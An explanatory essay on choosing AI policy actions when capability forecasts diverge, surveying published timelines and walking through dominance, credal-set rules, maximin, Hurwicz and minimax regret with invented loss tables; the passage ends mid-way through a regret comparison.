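# Choosing actions when forecasts of AI capability diverge

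## Why do forecasts of AI capability not settle what to do?

AI forecasters try to estimate when AI systems will reach a given level of ability and how fast they will improve after that. Governments, AI companies and charitable funders use these estimates when deciding how soon to write safety rules, how much research to fund, and whether to restrict the most powerful systems. The estimates differ widely. Some forecasters expect AI to replace human AI researchers in 2027, while the typical expert on a large standing panel expects human-level performance across office and professional work around 2050.

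Much of this debate uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Other forecasters prefer "transformative AI", meaning AI that has very large effects on the world, whatever its exact abilities. Neither term has an agreed definition, so a forecast date is of little use unless the forecaster also defines the term.

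### Current forecasts

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, which published the widely read scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive during 2027. This means, roughly, AI so capable that an AI company would choose it with no human researchers over the best human team in the world with no AI. The update also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

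The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts alongside "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting world events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their answers from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert sees an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median forecast of 2050 assumes that this happens, so an expert who held both median views would see about a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050.

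Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, has run Anthony's question *When will the first general AI system be devised* since 2020 (Anthony, 2020). Its definition of such a system, which Manifold's question of the same title repeats, includes passing a two-hour conversation test against judges who try to expose the machine. The Metaculus users' median forecast was June 2033 in October 2025. A copy of the page at Longterm Wiki gives a median of September 2032 as of 15 March 2026.

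The philosopher Toby Ord gives a personal estimate in Forethought's 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*. He estimates when there will be AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress.

| Source | Date of forecast | Target | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | No single range |
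| Anthony, on Metaculus | October 2025 | First general AI system | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 (middle half) |
| Ord, for Forethought | 2026 | Transformative AI | 2038 | 3 to 100 years away (middle 80%) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 | 2039 to 2065 (middle half) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2047 | Not given |

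The forecasts differ partly because they define AI capability differently. A machine could replace AI researchers while remaining a poor lawyer or too expensive to use. The AI Futures forecasts are also conditional. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains that they describe what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it. A government cannot treat such a date as fixed, because it could decide to slow development itself.

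The forecasts still differ widely. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. That target is at least as demanding, in ability, as the panel's AGI, yet the panel's median answers together imply about a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039.

The panel answered six months before the evidence that most changed the AI Futures group's views. In November METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues took this to imply that AI itself was accelerating progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, in the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of so large an effect by November had been under 4 per cent. Four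 METR researchers had spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, but according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. Outsiders therefore have little means of checking METR's estimate.

Commentators who read the same report drew different conclusions. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks overstate AI capability because they favour tidy tasks with a clear pass or fail. On his reading of OpenAI's internal data, the length of real research tasks that its systems complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than the fast forecasts implied.

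Forecasters who expected faster progress have recently been more accurate, up to a point. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that nearly every group had expected it to be too slow, superforecasters most of all, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In one small example, experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected the longest software task that AI could complete with 80 per cent reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. These results are a reason to give somewhat less weight to the forecasts with the most distant dates, although 18 months of short-range scores cannot show who is right about the 2040s.

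### What forecasting methods can support

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the main forecasting methods for the research organisation RAND, finds real predictive value in a few of the inputs. Trends in computing power follow from the economics of hardware, and the computation used to train leading models has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Scaling laws, the observed relationships between a model's performance and the computation and data used to train it, have held over several orders of magnitude. Investment is also informative because firms are risking their own money, though Sarma and colleagues add that the biggest spenders also make the boldest predictions and may be spending mainly because they fear a rival.

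Turning these inputs into a date requires a further assumption, and the methods are weaker at this step. One family of models estimates when computers will match the processing capacity of the human brain. Estimates of that capacity differ by orders of magnitude, and modest changes to them can move the forecast by decades. Survey results are sensitive to wording. In 2023, AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. The first median had been 2060 a year earlier. Prediction platforms have good records on short-range questions, but they must narrow "AGI" into something a referee can judge, which probably makes their dates earlier. 80,000 Hours reviewed five groups of forecasters in *Shrinking AGI timelines* and judged none of them especially reliable.

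Sarma and colleagues disclose that language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) drafted most of the RAND report, which affects how much weight to give it. The human researchers directed and revised the work. They found invented papers and misattributed quotations in the drafts, and then checked every reference. The report also recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, but three such organisations built the models that drafted it. Because the report collects existing research and adds no new data, it is more useful as a guide to the methods than as further evidence for any predicted date.

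Its most useful finding concerns disagreement among people who share both definitions and data. Sarma and colleagues observe that colleagues with similar training, in the same organisation, often reach very different conclusions from the same information. They trace this to a few unsettled questions:

- **Capability.** Will more computation and data, applied to existing kinds of model, produce general intelligence? Both camps can accept every scaling law measured so far. They differ over whether the trend will continue and whether it leads to the right place, since a model might keep improving at prediction and still lack, say, causal reasoning.
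- **Diffusion.** How long will it take for an ability to change the economy? Factories in the United States adopted electricity decades before productivity rose across whole sectors. Software spreads faster, and nobody knows by how much that shortens the delay.
- **Takeoff.** Once AI does part of the work of AI research, how much does progress speed up? The answer depends on how far machines can replace researchers, a quantity that forecasters can at present only guess.

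All three concern conditions outside the range of existing observations, so forecasters can share the same observations and still disagree. Even if they agreed, they could still be very uncertain. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, split the variation in their experts' forecasts into disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty, and found that each accounts for roughly half.

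### Why planning for the most likely date fails

In his essay for Forethought, Ord concludes that most people should hold broad timelines rather than short or long ones. He gives two reasons. First, when many informed people disagree for years, a narrow forecast requires near-certainty that equally informed people are wrong, though they turn out to be right about half the time. Second, the experts' own distributions are already broad. Before the November update, the forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, for when AI would match top human experts peaked in 2028. Yet he gave only a 27 per cent chance of arrival by then, with a median of 2030 and a middle 80 per cent running from 2027 to beyond 2050.

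Ord divides that distribution by American presidential terms. The current term gets 28 per cent, the next 35, the one after that 13, and all later terms together 24. By Kokotajlo's estimate, an official who planned only for the most likely term would have a 65 per cent chance of planning for the wrong one. The plan would include no protection against early arrival and no work that becomes useful only after a decade.

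Ord's first reason is open to challenge because it assumes that the people who disagree are about equally good at forecasting. If Todd's scoring is a guide, they are not, and those who expect faster progress deserve more weight. Even then, the forecast is not narrow. Lifland and colleagues, who moved furthest, still leave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI surpassing top experts will not arrive before 2028. Zvi, who takes a 2027 arrival very seriously, rejects any plan that needs more time than that, but he also rejects any plan that has no fallback if the decisive events come later.

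The central estimate also changes often. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. Another revision followed in November. Such forecasts have recently changed in less time than it takes to develop laws and research programmes.

### Actions, branches and losses

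Even if forecasters agreed, their forecast would give the chance of each course AI might take, but not how much harm each course would do, how far a given measure would reduce that harm, or what the measure would cost. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that two people who accept identical forecasts may still choose differently because their aims, options, constraints and tolerance for risk differ.

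Comparing choices therefore requires more than dates. An *action* is something the decision-maker can choose, such as funding a research programme or passing a law. A *branch* is one of the distinct courses that AI capability might take, such as fast, middle or slow progress, and it includes the state of the world when AI arrives as well as the date. As Ord points out, if AI arrived in 2028, the companies and technologies around it would probably be much the same as now, whereas by 2035 there could be different leading firms, a different balance in chip production and very different public attitudes to regulation.

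*Deep uncertainty* means that the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities of the branches or the model linking actions to outcomes. In roulette, by contrast, everyone knows the odds and the payouts. AI policy is much closer to deep uncertainty than to roulette because capability, diffusion and takeoff are all disputed.

Dividing the range of forecasts into branches requires judgement. Sarma and colleagues group expert opinion into people who expect scaling to deliver AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s, people who think new methods must come first, and people who expect slow economic change whatever the technology can do. These views give a rough basis for fast, middle and slow branches, though the third can be combined with either of the others. Their analysis largely leaves out a fourth possibility, in which technical limits, tight credit or a public backlash stop progress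 for years. For planning, they favour scenarios that are plausible, consequential and demanding to prepare for, much as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. Broad branches also stay useful longer than predictions tied to specific dates. The International AI Safety Report, an assessment of what AI systems can do and the risks they pose, came out in January 2025 and needed two updates before the year ended because capabilities were advancing too quickly for an annual report.

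A *loss table* gives the total loss from each action in each branch, which is the cost of the action plus the harm that remains after it. The table below uses invented figures in arbitrary units to compare three actions: adding no new measure, funding an assurance programme (work such as evaluation, audit and monitoring that produces evidence about whether an AI system is safe), and imposing strict limits on AI development.

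| Action | Cost | Remaining harm (fast, middle, slow) | Total loss: fast | Total loss: middle | Total loss: slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new measure | 0 | 100, 20, 0 | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Assurance programme | 5 | 60, 10, 0 | 65 | 15 | 5 |
| Strict limits | 30 | 20, 0, 0 | 50 | 30 | 30 |

Each branch has a different best action. Strict limits lose least if progress is fast, the assurance programme loses least if it is moderate, and doing nothing new loses least if it is slow. People who are sure of different branches will therefore argue for different policies even if they accept every number in the table.

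The table can also be used to measure how much worse it can be to plan only for the most likely branch. Someone might put slow progress at 50 per cent, fast at 30 and middle at 20. Planning for slow progress means adding no new measures, which has a probability-weighted average loss of 34 (30 from the fast branch, 4 from the middle and none from the slow). The average is 25 for the assurance programme and 36 for strict limits. The programme has the lowest average loss even though this person thinks slow progress, in which it brings a loss and no benefit, is as likely as the other two branches combined.

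That calculation needs probabilities, which the forecasters dispute. The losses are disputable too. The table assumes that assurance removes 40 units of harm in the fast branch, but a critic might reply that evaluators would miss the most dangerous behaviour. If the programme removed fewer than 5 units there, it would not cover its cost even if fast progress were certain.

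## When is one action better under every forecast?

In decision theory, one action dominates another if it loses less however AI develops. People who disagree about the forecast can still agree to discard the dominated action, because the comparison requires no probabilities.

### Strict and weak dominance

Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, define dominance over a list of possible states of the world, which here are the branches. Their definition uses welfare, so for losses the inequalities turn round. Write L(a, s) for the total loss from action a in branch s. Then:

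- Action d *weakly dominates* action c if L(d, s) ≤ L(c, s) in every branch and L(d, s) < L(c, s) in at least one.
- Action d *strictly dominates* action c if L(d, s) < L(c, s) in every branch.

Dominance without a qualifier usually means the weak form, the only one that Dominitz and Manski define.

No action in the loss table dominates another, because each of the three loses least in a different branch.

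Suppose someone now proposes an audit scheme that costs 8 and leaves the same harm as the assurance programme.

| Action | Cost | Total loss: fast | Total loss: middle | Total loss: slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance programme | 5 | 65 | 15 | 5 |
| Audit scheme | 8 | 68 | 18 | 8 |

The audit scheme loses 3 more than the programme in every branch, so the programme strictly dominates it. People certain of fast progress and people certain of slow progress should both reject the scheme while the programme is available. Without the programme, the scheme would be a serious candidate, since it loses 68 in the fast branch, compared with 100 for doing nothing.

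The programme itself fails to dominate doing nothing only because it loses 5 units in the slow branch. A side benefit could offset that loss, for example if evaluators found ordinary security flaws worth fixing whatever AI can do. If the benefit were worth exactly 5 units, the two actions would tie in that branch and the programme would weakly dominate. With a larger benefit it would strictly dominate, and with a smaller one it would not dominate.

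### Why nearly everyone accepts the rule

Dominitz and Manski report "essentially consensus" among researchers that a decision-maker should eliminate dominated actions if finding them requires no resources. Switching from a dominated action to the one that dominates it improves the result in at least one branch and worsens it in none, so the decision-maker doesn't need to judge which branch is likely or how much risk to accept.

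The statistician Leonard Savage made a similar argument with a story that Pearl (2016) retells in *The Sure-Thing Principle*. A businessman is considering buying a property shortly before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would, so he concludes that he should buy without waiting for the result. Savage wrote that he knew of no other extralogical principle of decision "that finds such ready acceptance", but he admitted that it seldom settles a decision. In AI policy, this is because a measure with any drawback is usually worse than inaction in the scenario where no harm occurs.

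Whether one action dominates another also depends on which branches are listed. Dominitz and Manski warn that an unrealistically short list makes some actions look dominated when they are not. In the loss table, someone who leaves out the slow branch will find that the programme dominates doing nothing, while someone who leaves out the fast branch will find that doing nothing dominates strict limits. Each would consider the other's favoured policy indefensible, and each would be right about their own shortened table. Manski calls such opposed and poorly founded beliefs "dueling certitudes".

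A list can also be too long. Someone could add an unlikely branch in which the programme's evaluators all miss the same problem and the audit scheme catches it. The programme would then no longer dominate the scheme, and with enough such additions hardly any action would dominate another. Dominitz and Manski think a good list should neither assume false knowledge nor ignore credible evidence, but they concede that the meaning of "credible" is the central open issue. People who use dominance therefore don't have to agree on how probable each branch is, but they can still disagree about which branches to include.

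### Uncertain outcomes within a branch

The loss table gives a single number for each action in each branch, but the programme's loss of 65 under fast progress is more realistically treated as the average of several possible results. *Stochastic dominance* compares actions by their whole spread of possible results. Action d stochastically dominates action c if, for every level of loss t, the chance of losing more than t is no higher under d than under c, and it is lower for at least one level.

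Suppose that in the fast branch doing nothing leads to a loss of 60 or 140 with equal chances, an average of 100. The table below compares this with two versions of the programme, each with an average loss of 65. The steady version leads to a loss of 25 or 105 with equal chances. The erratic version has a three-in-four chance of a loss of 10 and a one-in-four chance of a loss of 230, perhaps because a company trusts a clean evaluation and releases a dangerous system.

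| Chance of losing more than | 20 | 50 | 100 | 120 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new measure | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Steady programme | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Erratic programme | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The steady programme stochastically dominates doing nothing within this branch. An unlucky programme can lose more than lucky inaction (105 against 60), but for any given loss, the programme is no more likely than inaction to exceed it. Everyone who prefers smaller losses and judges gambles by their expected utility therefore has reason to choose it, whether they are cautious or bold. The erratic programme has the same average loss but does not dominate, because it has a one-in-four chance of losing more than 200, while inaction has none. Someone who cares only about the average would still fund the erratic programme, but someone who fears extreme losses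 above all might not.

If action A stochastically dominates action B in every branch, and neither action changes the probabilities of the branches, A also dominates B overall, whatever those probabilities are. Without a side benefit, the assurance programme cannot dominate doing nothing in this way, because it always loses at least its cost of 5, whereas doing nothing loses nothing if progress is slow. As long as slow progress is possible, the programme has a higher chance than doing nothing of losing more than 1 unit, for example.

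### Agreement across a set of probabilities

One action dominates another only if, in effect, every conceivable forecaster would agree that it is better, including one who is certain that progress will be slow. Few real forecasters are that certain, and a weaker kind of agreement is often enough.

Let p be the chance a forecaster gives to fast progress and q the chance of middle progress, which leaves 1 − p − q for slow progress. Compared with doing nothing, the assurance programme removes 40 units of harm in the fast branch and 10 in the middle branch, and it costs 5 in all three. Its expected saving is therefore

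40p + 10q − 5.

Because q cannot be negative, the saving is at least 40p − 5, which is positive whenever p is above 5/40, or 12.5 per cent. The programme does not dominate doing nothing, but every forecaster who gives the fast branch more than 12.5 per cent should prefer it, however they divide the remaining probability. Some forecasters below that level should prefer it too. For example, someone who puts fast progress at 5 per cent should prefer the programme if they put middle progress above 30 per cent.

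The same method can be used to compare the programme with strict limits. Strict limits remove 40 more units of harm than the programme in the fast branch and 10 more in the middle branch, but they cost 25 more, so their expected advantage over the programme is 40p + 10q − 25. For a given p, this is largest when the forecaster assigns all the remaining probability to the middle branch, which makes it 30p − 15. That is negative whenever p is below 50 per cent. Forecasters who put the probability of fast progress between 12.5 and 50 per cent should therefore rank the programme first, however they divide the remaining probability between the other two branches.

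These thresholds depend on the invented losses. If the programme removed 20 units of harm in the fast branch instead of 40, forecasters would need to give that branch a probability above 25 per cent to guarantee that they agreed.

Decision theorists have general rules for choosing with a range of probabilities. They call the range a *credal set*, meaning, as *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices* (2022) explains, the set of probability assignments that fit what the decision-maker knows. It can represent one person's vague beliefs or the spread of views on a panel. Two rules for discarding actions are common:

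- *Maximality* discards an action if some single alternative has a lower expected loss under every assignment in the set. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) names Peter Walley as its champion and traces it back to work by Robert Aumann in 1962.
- *E-admissibility*, which Isaac Levi proposed, keeps an action only if at least one assignment in the set gives it the lowest expected loss of all the available actions.

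Suppose a panel's estimates of the probability of fast progress range from 5 to 40 per cent, and its members divide the remaining probability among the other outcomes in every possible way. Both rules eliminate strict limits, because every member expects the programme to lose less than strict limits would. Both keep the programme and doing nothing, because a member who gives fast progress a 5 per cent chance and slow progress 95 per cent expects the programme to lose 3 more than doing nothing. If the lowest estimate for fast progress rose to 15 per cent, both rules would leave only the programme.

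Maximality and E-admissibility always agree when there are only two options, but can disagree when there are more. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) explains that under maximality an option can survive by beating each rival under a different probability, whereas E-admissibility requires one probability under which it beats them all. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, illustrates this with a coin whose chance of landing heads is between 28 and 70 per cent. One option pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, another pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, and a safe option pays 2.35 either way. The safe option beats the first if heads is fairly likely and the second if heads is fairly unlikely. It therefore survives under maximality but not under E-admissibility, because no single chance of heads makes it the best of the three.

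Troffaes gives a reason to favour E-admissibility here. Choosing the tails bet with a probability of 20 per cent and the mixed bet with 80 per cent gives an expected payment of 2.4 whether the coin lands heads or tails, more than the certain 2.35. A legislature can hardly pass a law at random, but a funder can sometimes get a similar effect by splitting a budget between two programmes, if each programme's benefits rise in proportion to its funding.

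### What to do when the forecasters are not unanimous

Truman Bewley's *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (2002) bases a theory of choice on this kind of agreement. In it, a person prefers one option to another only if its expected value is higher under every probability distribution in the set. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) calls this the unanimity rule, since the experts must all agree. When they disagree, the rule ranks neither option above the other. Any small improvement to one option would break a tie, but it may not resolve this kind of disagreement. For example, cutting the programme's cost from 5 to 4 would not persuade the panel member who puts fast progress at 5 per cent and slow at 95, because that person would still expect the programme to do 2 worse than inaction.

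Bewley fills the gap by assuming inertia, which means that people stay with the status quo unless they prefer an alternative. For the panel with estimates from 5 to 40 per cent, inertia means no new measure. If a government were already running the programme, the same panel with the same loss table would keep it, so the outcome would depend on what the government had done before anyone consulted the forecasters. Bewley argues that inertia is consistent with rationality, not that rationality requires it. Someone who thinks that inaction is itself a dangerous choice can therefore accept the unanimity rule and reject inertia, but then needs another way to choose between the remaining actions, such as the worst-case or regret rules.

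Another option is to require less agreement. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) studies decision-makers who hold several sets of probabilities and accept a comparison if every member of at least one set supports it. They can then rank more pairs of actions, but their preferences can be intransitive, so they may rank A over B and B over C without ranking A over C.

All these rules are easiest to interpret when the forecasters share one loss table. If each of them then expects the programme to lose less, it also has the lower expected loss under any weighted average of their probabilities. Unanimity is harder to use when people also differ in their values. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) recalls results by Hylland and Zeckhauser and by Mongin showing that a planner who combines the preferences of people with different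 beliefs, and respects every unanimous preference, ends up following one person alone. Agreement may also rest on incompatible reasons. One official might support an audit law because she expects fast progress and fears the harm, while a large company that expects slow progress supports it because the paperwork would burden smaller rivals. Their agreement would be poor evidence that the law reduces harm.

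### When an action changes the probabilities

Everything so far assumes that the choice of action does not affect which branch comes about. If it does, choosing the dominant action can be a mistake. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She takes "I will pass" and "I won't pass" as her two states. In each state she has more fun if she does not study, so not studying looks dominant. She wrongly ignores that studying makes her more likely to pass.

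The same mistake is possible in AI policy. Take a separate invented case with one bad branch and one good branch, and limits on development that are much cheaper than those in the loss table. Without limits, the loss is 100 in the bad branch and 0 in the good one. Limits cost 5 in both, which makes the losses 105 and 5. Having no limits appears to dominate strictly. But suppose the limits cut the chance of the bad branch from 40 to 10 per cent. The expected loss is then

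- without limits, 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 0 = 40;
- with limits, 0.1 × 105 + 0.9 × 5 = 15.

The limits always add 5 units of loss and the bad branch causes 100 units of harm, so the limits lower the expected loss whenever they reduce the chance of the bad branch by more than 5 percentage points.

A lower loss in every branch guarantees a lower expected loss only if each branch has the same probability under both actions. Pearl includes this condition in his corrected sure-thing principle. He credits the philosopher Richard Jeffrey with a clear example of what goes wrong without it. Jeffrey changed Savage's presidential election into a mayoral one in which the businessman's purchase would help the Democrat win. If the businessman thinks the Democrat would be a disaster for the city, buying before the election can be a terrible deal because it makes that win more likely, even if buying would be a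 good deal once the result is known, whoever wins.

Jeffrey's remedy was to apply the principle only where states and acts are independent. Pearl considers this too strict, because the principle can fail only when the act causally affects the state. For example, governments may be more likely to fund assurance when they see AI advancing quickly, so funding and fast progress tend to occur together. If the funding does not cause the fast progress, this correlation does not invalidate a dominance argument.

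Pearl describes how better detection of a disease moves people with mild cases from the group doctors count as healthy to the group they count as ill. Average survival then rises in both groups, although no patient lives longer. Branches defined by what evaluators have found would have the same problem. Better testing would move borderline cases from "no dangerous ability found" to "dangerous ability found", and the average loss could fall in both branches even though no harm was prevented.

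Some philosophers doubt dominance reasoning even when the action has no causal effect on the state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* traces the dispute to Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A player can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the player to take both. *Timeless Decision Theory* explains that the player can no longer affect the contents and so gains $1,000 by taking both, yet the people who take one box end up rich. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells favour taking both but reject the usual reason, using counterexamples to argue that the causal dominance principle is false. Newcomb's problem depends on a predictor of the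 decision-maker's own choice, which few AI policy decisions involve. Many of those decisions could, however, change the course of AI development, so the condition that the action must not affect the state matters more for policy.

The usual repair is to redefine the states so that the action cannot affect them. Each state then describes how the world would respond to either choice. For the invented limits, this gives three states:

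| State | Chance | Loss without limits | Loss with limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad with or without limits | 10% | 100 | 105 |
| Bad only without limits | 30% | 100 | 5 |
| Good with or without limits | 60% | 0 | 5 |

Neither action dominates now, and the expected losses are still 40 and 15. The new table also reveals the assumption that limits never cause the bad outcome. A critic might reply that they could, by driving development to a less careful country. Including that possibility requires a fourth state, in which the loss is 0 without limits and 105 with them. If the critic takes this state's probability from the 60 per cent in the last row, limits have the lower expected loss until its probability reaches 25 per cent.

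The main loss table needs the same care because strict limits could slow AI down. Its branches should describe how fast AI would progress if nobody took a new measure, which is close to what the AI Futures Project forecasts when it assumes that no government steps in. Any slowing from the limits then appears as a reduction in harm, from 100 to 20 in the fast branch, and the probabilities stay the same for all three actions. If "fast" meant the pace after the limits took effect, each action would need its own probabilities, and the 50 per cent threshold between the programme and strict limits would no longer follow.

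## Which action do the main decision rules choose when none is best everywhere?

None of the three actions in the loss table dominates another, so a decision-maker who cannot settle on one forecast needs a further rule. Decision theorists have proposed several, and Dominitz and Manski point out that the theory treats each as reasonable and none as more intelligent than the rest. The best-known rules turn each action's losses into a single score, and the decision-maker takes the action with the lowest score. The rules compute this score differently, and each of the three actions scores lowest under at least one of them.

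### Expected loss and equal weights

The *expected loss* of action a is its average loss, weighted by the probability p(s) of each branch s:

E(a) = Σ p(s) L(a, s).

The main argument for maximising expected utility comes from a theorem that Savage published in 1954. As Anderson and Zachary (2022) explain in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, anyone whose choices satisfy a set of plausible conditions acts as if they assigned a probability to every scenario and maximised expected utility. A rule that implies no probabilities will therefore break one of those conditions in some case. But the theorem does not show which probabilities to use, so two forecasters whose AI timelines differ by decades can both satisfy every condition and still choose different policies.

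Someone with no reason to think one branch likelier than another might give them all the same probability. With n branches, the score is then

(1/n) Σ L(a, s).

The principle of insufficient reason treats the forecasts as equally likely and favours the action with the lowest average. The averages are 40 for no new measure, 28.3 for the assurance programme and 36.7 for strict limits, so it chooses the assurance programme. Critics object that someone who doesn't know the probabilities can't know that they are equal.

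### Maximin and Hurwicz's rule

*Maximin* uses no probabilities. Each action's score is its largest loss in any branch:

W(a) = max over s of L(a, s).

Maximin gets its name from the welfare version of the rule, which maximises minimum welfare. Statisticians who work with losses call the same rule minimax. Abraham Wald developed it for people who lack prior probabilities, and Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, quotes him calling it a reasonable solution in that situation. The worst losses are 100 for no new measure, 65 for assurance and 50 for strict limits, so the rule chooses strict limits. Its attraction is the guarantee that the government will lose no more than 50 in any listed branch.

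Savage called maximin "ultrapessimistic" and objected that in some cases no amount of evidence would change the decision. Manski confirms that a doctor who used maximin to choose between treatments would ignore the results of a clinical trial. Similarly, an AI regulator who used maximin would keep strict limits despite years of evidence for slow progress, until someone removed fast progress from the list of possibilities.

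Economists often object that maximin amounts to unlimited risk aversion, and Anderson and Zachary give the mathematics. Suppose someone assigns a probability of 5 per cent to fast progress and 95 per cent to slow progress, and measures how bad a loss L is by exp(kL), where a larger k means a greater fear of large losses. At k = 0.05, assurance has a lower average badness than limits (2.5 against 4.9), but at k = 0.1, limits have the lower average (26.5 against 34.8). For large enough k, the action with the smallest worst loss has the lowest average badness, however unlikely the worst branch is, as long as it is possible. Defenders of maximin reply that this argument assumes a probability for each branch, which they say nobody has.

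The economist Leonid Hurwicz, who later shared a Nobel prize for other work, proposed a less pessimistic rule in 1951. It mixes each action's worst and best losses:

H(a) = α × (largest loss) + (1 − α) × (smallest loss),

where α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the worst case. For the loss table the scores are

- no new measure: 100α;
- assurance programme: 5 + 60α;
- strict limits: 30 + 20α.

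Taking no new measure has the lowest score if α is below 1/8, assurance has the lowest if α is between 1/8 and 5/8, and strict limits have the lowest if α is above 5/8. At α = 1 the rule is the same as maximin. People who disagree about the forecast may find it no easier to agree on α, because no observation could show that one person's degree of pessimism is correct.

Hurwicz also tried to show why someone in complete ignorance should consider only the best and worst cases. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) gives a simplified version of his proof. The proof relies mainly on two assumptions. It should not matter which branch carries which loss, or whether an analyst merges two branches when each action has the same outcome in both. Together with consistent preferences and a mild form of dominance, these assumptions imply that any two actions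 with the same best and worst outcomes are equally good.

This conclusion is hard to accept. A free reporting scheme that removed all harm in the middle branch and changed nothing elsewhere would have losses of 100, 0 and 0. It would weakly dominate doing nothing, which loses 100, 20 and 0, yet both would have a Hurwicz score of 100α. The decision-maker can avoid this tie by discarding dominated actions first, but the middle-branch harm from doing nothing could still rise from 20 to 100 without affecting its score.

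### Minimax regret

Savage suggested a different rule in 1951, in a review of Wald's book. The *regret* of an action in a branch is how much more it loses there than the best available action:

R(a, s) = L(a, s) − min over b of L(b, s).

*Minimax regret* selects the action whose largest regret is smallest. The lowest losses available in the three branches are 50, 15 and 0.

| Action | Regret: fast | Regret: middle | Regret: slow | Largest regret |
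|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new measure | 50 | 5 | 0 | 50 |
| Assurance programme | 15 | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| Strict limits | 0 | 15 | 30 | 30 |

Assurance is never more than 15 units worse than the action a government would have chosen if it had known the future. Manski values this property because it directly measures how much ignorance of the true state worsens a decision. If the decision-maker averaged the regrets instead of taking the largest, the actions would rank the same as they do by expected loss.

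Planners have a practical reason to prefer minimax regret to maximin, because harm that no action can change drops out of the calculation. Anderson and Zachary give the example of British electricity planning, where the cost of a future hydrogen network could dominate the worst-case total even though it has nothing to do with how many power stations to build. In their simulation with three actions and two equally likely scenarios, with costs drawn at random between 0 and 1, the average cost was slightly lower under minimax regret (0.329) than under maximin (0.343).

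People sometimes confuse the two rules because neither uses probabilities. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that they lead to the same choice only in special cases. One such case is when the best achievable result is the same in every branch, but in the loss table it varies widely.

| Rule | No new measure | Assurance programme | Strict limits | Choice |
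|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 40 | 28.3 | 36.7 | Assurance |
| Maximin | 100 | 65 | 50 | Strict limits |
| Hurwicz, α = 0.1 | 10 | 11 | 32 | No new measure |
| Hurwicz, α = 0.5 | 50 | 35 | 40 | Assurance |
| Hurwicz, α = 0.75 | 75 | 50 | 45 | Strict limits |
| Minimax regret | 50 | 15 | 30 | Assurance |

### How an unchosen action can change the choice

Suppose an official also considers a full halt to AI development, with a loss of 20 if progress would have been fast and 90 in each of the other branches. The lowest available loss in the fast branch falls from 50 to 20, so every other action's regret there rises by 30.

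| Action | Regret: fast | Regret: middle | Regret: slow | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new measure | 80 | 5 | 0 | 80 |
| Assurance programme | 45 | 0 | 5 | 45 |
| Strict limits | 30 | 15 | 30 | 30 |
| Full halt | 0 | 75 | 90 | 90 |

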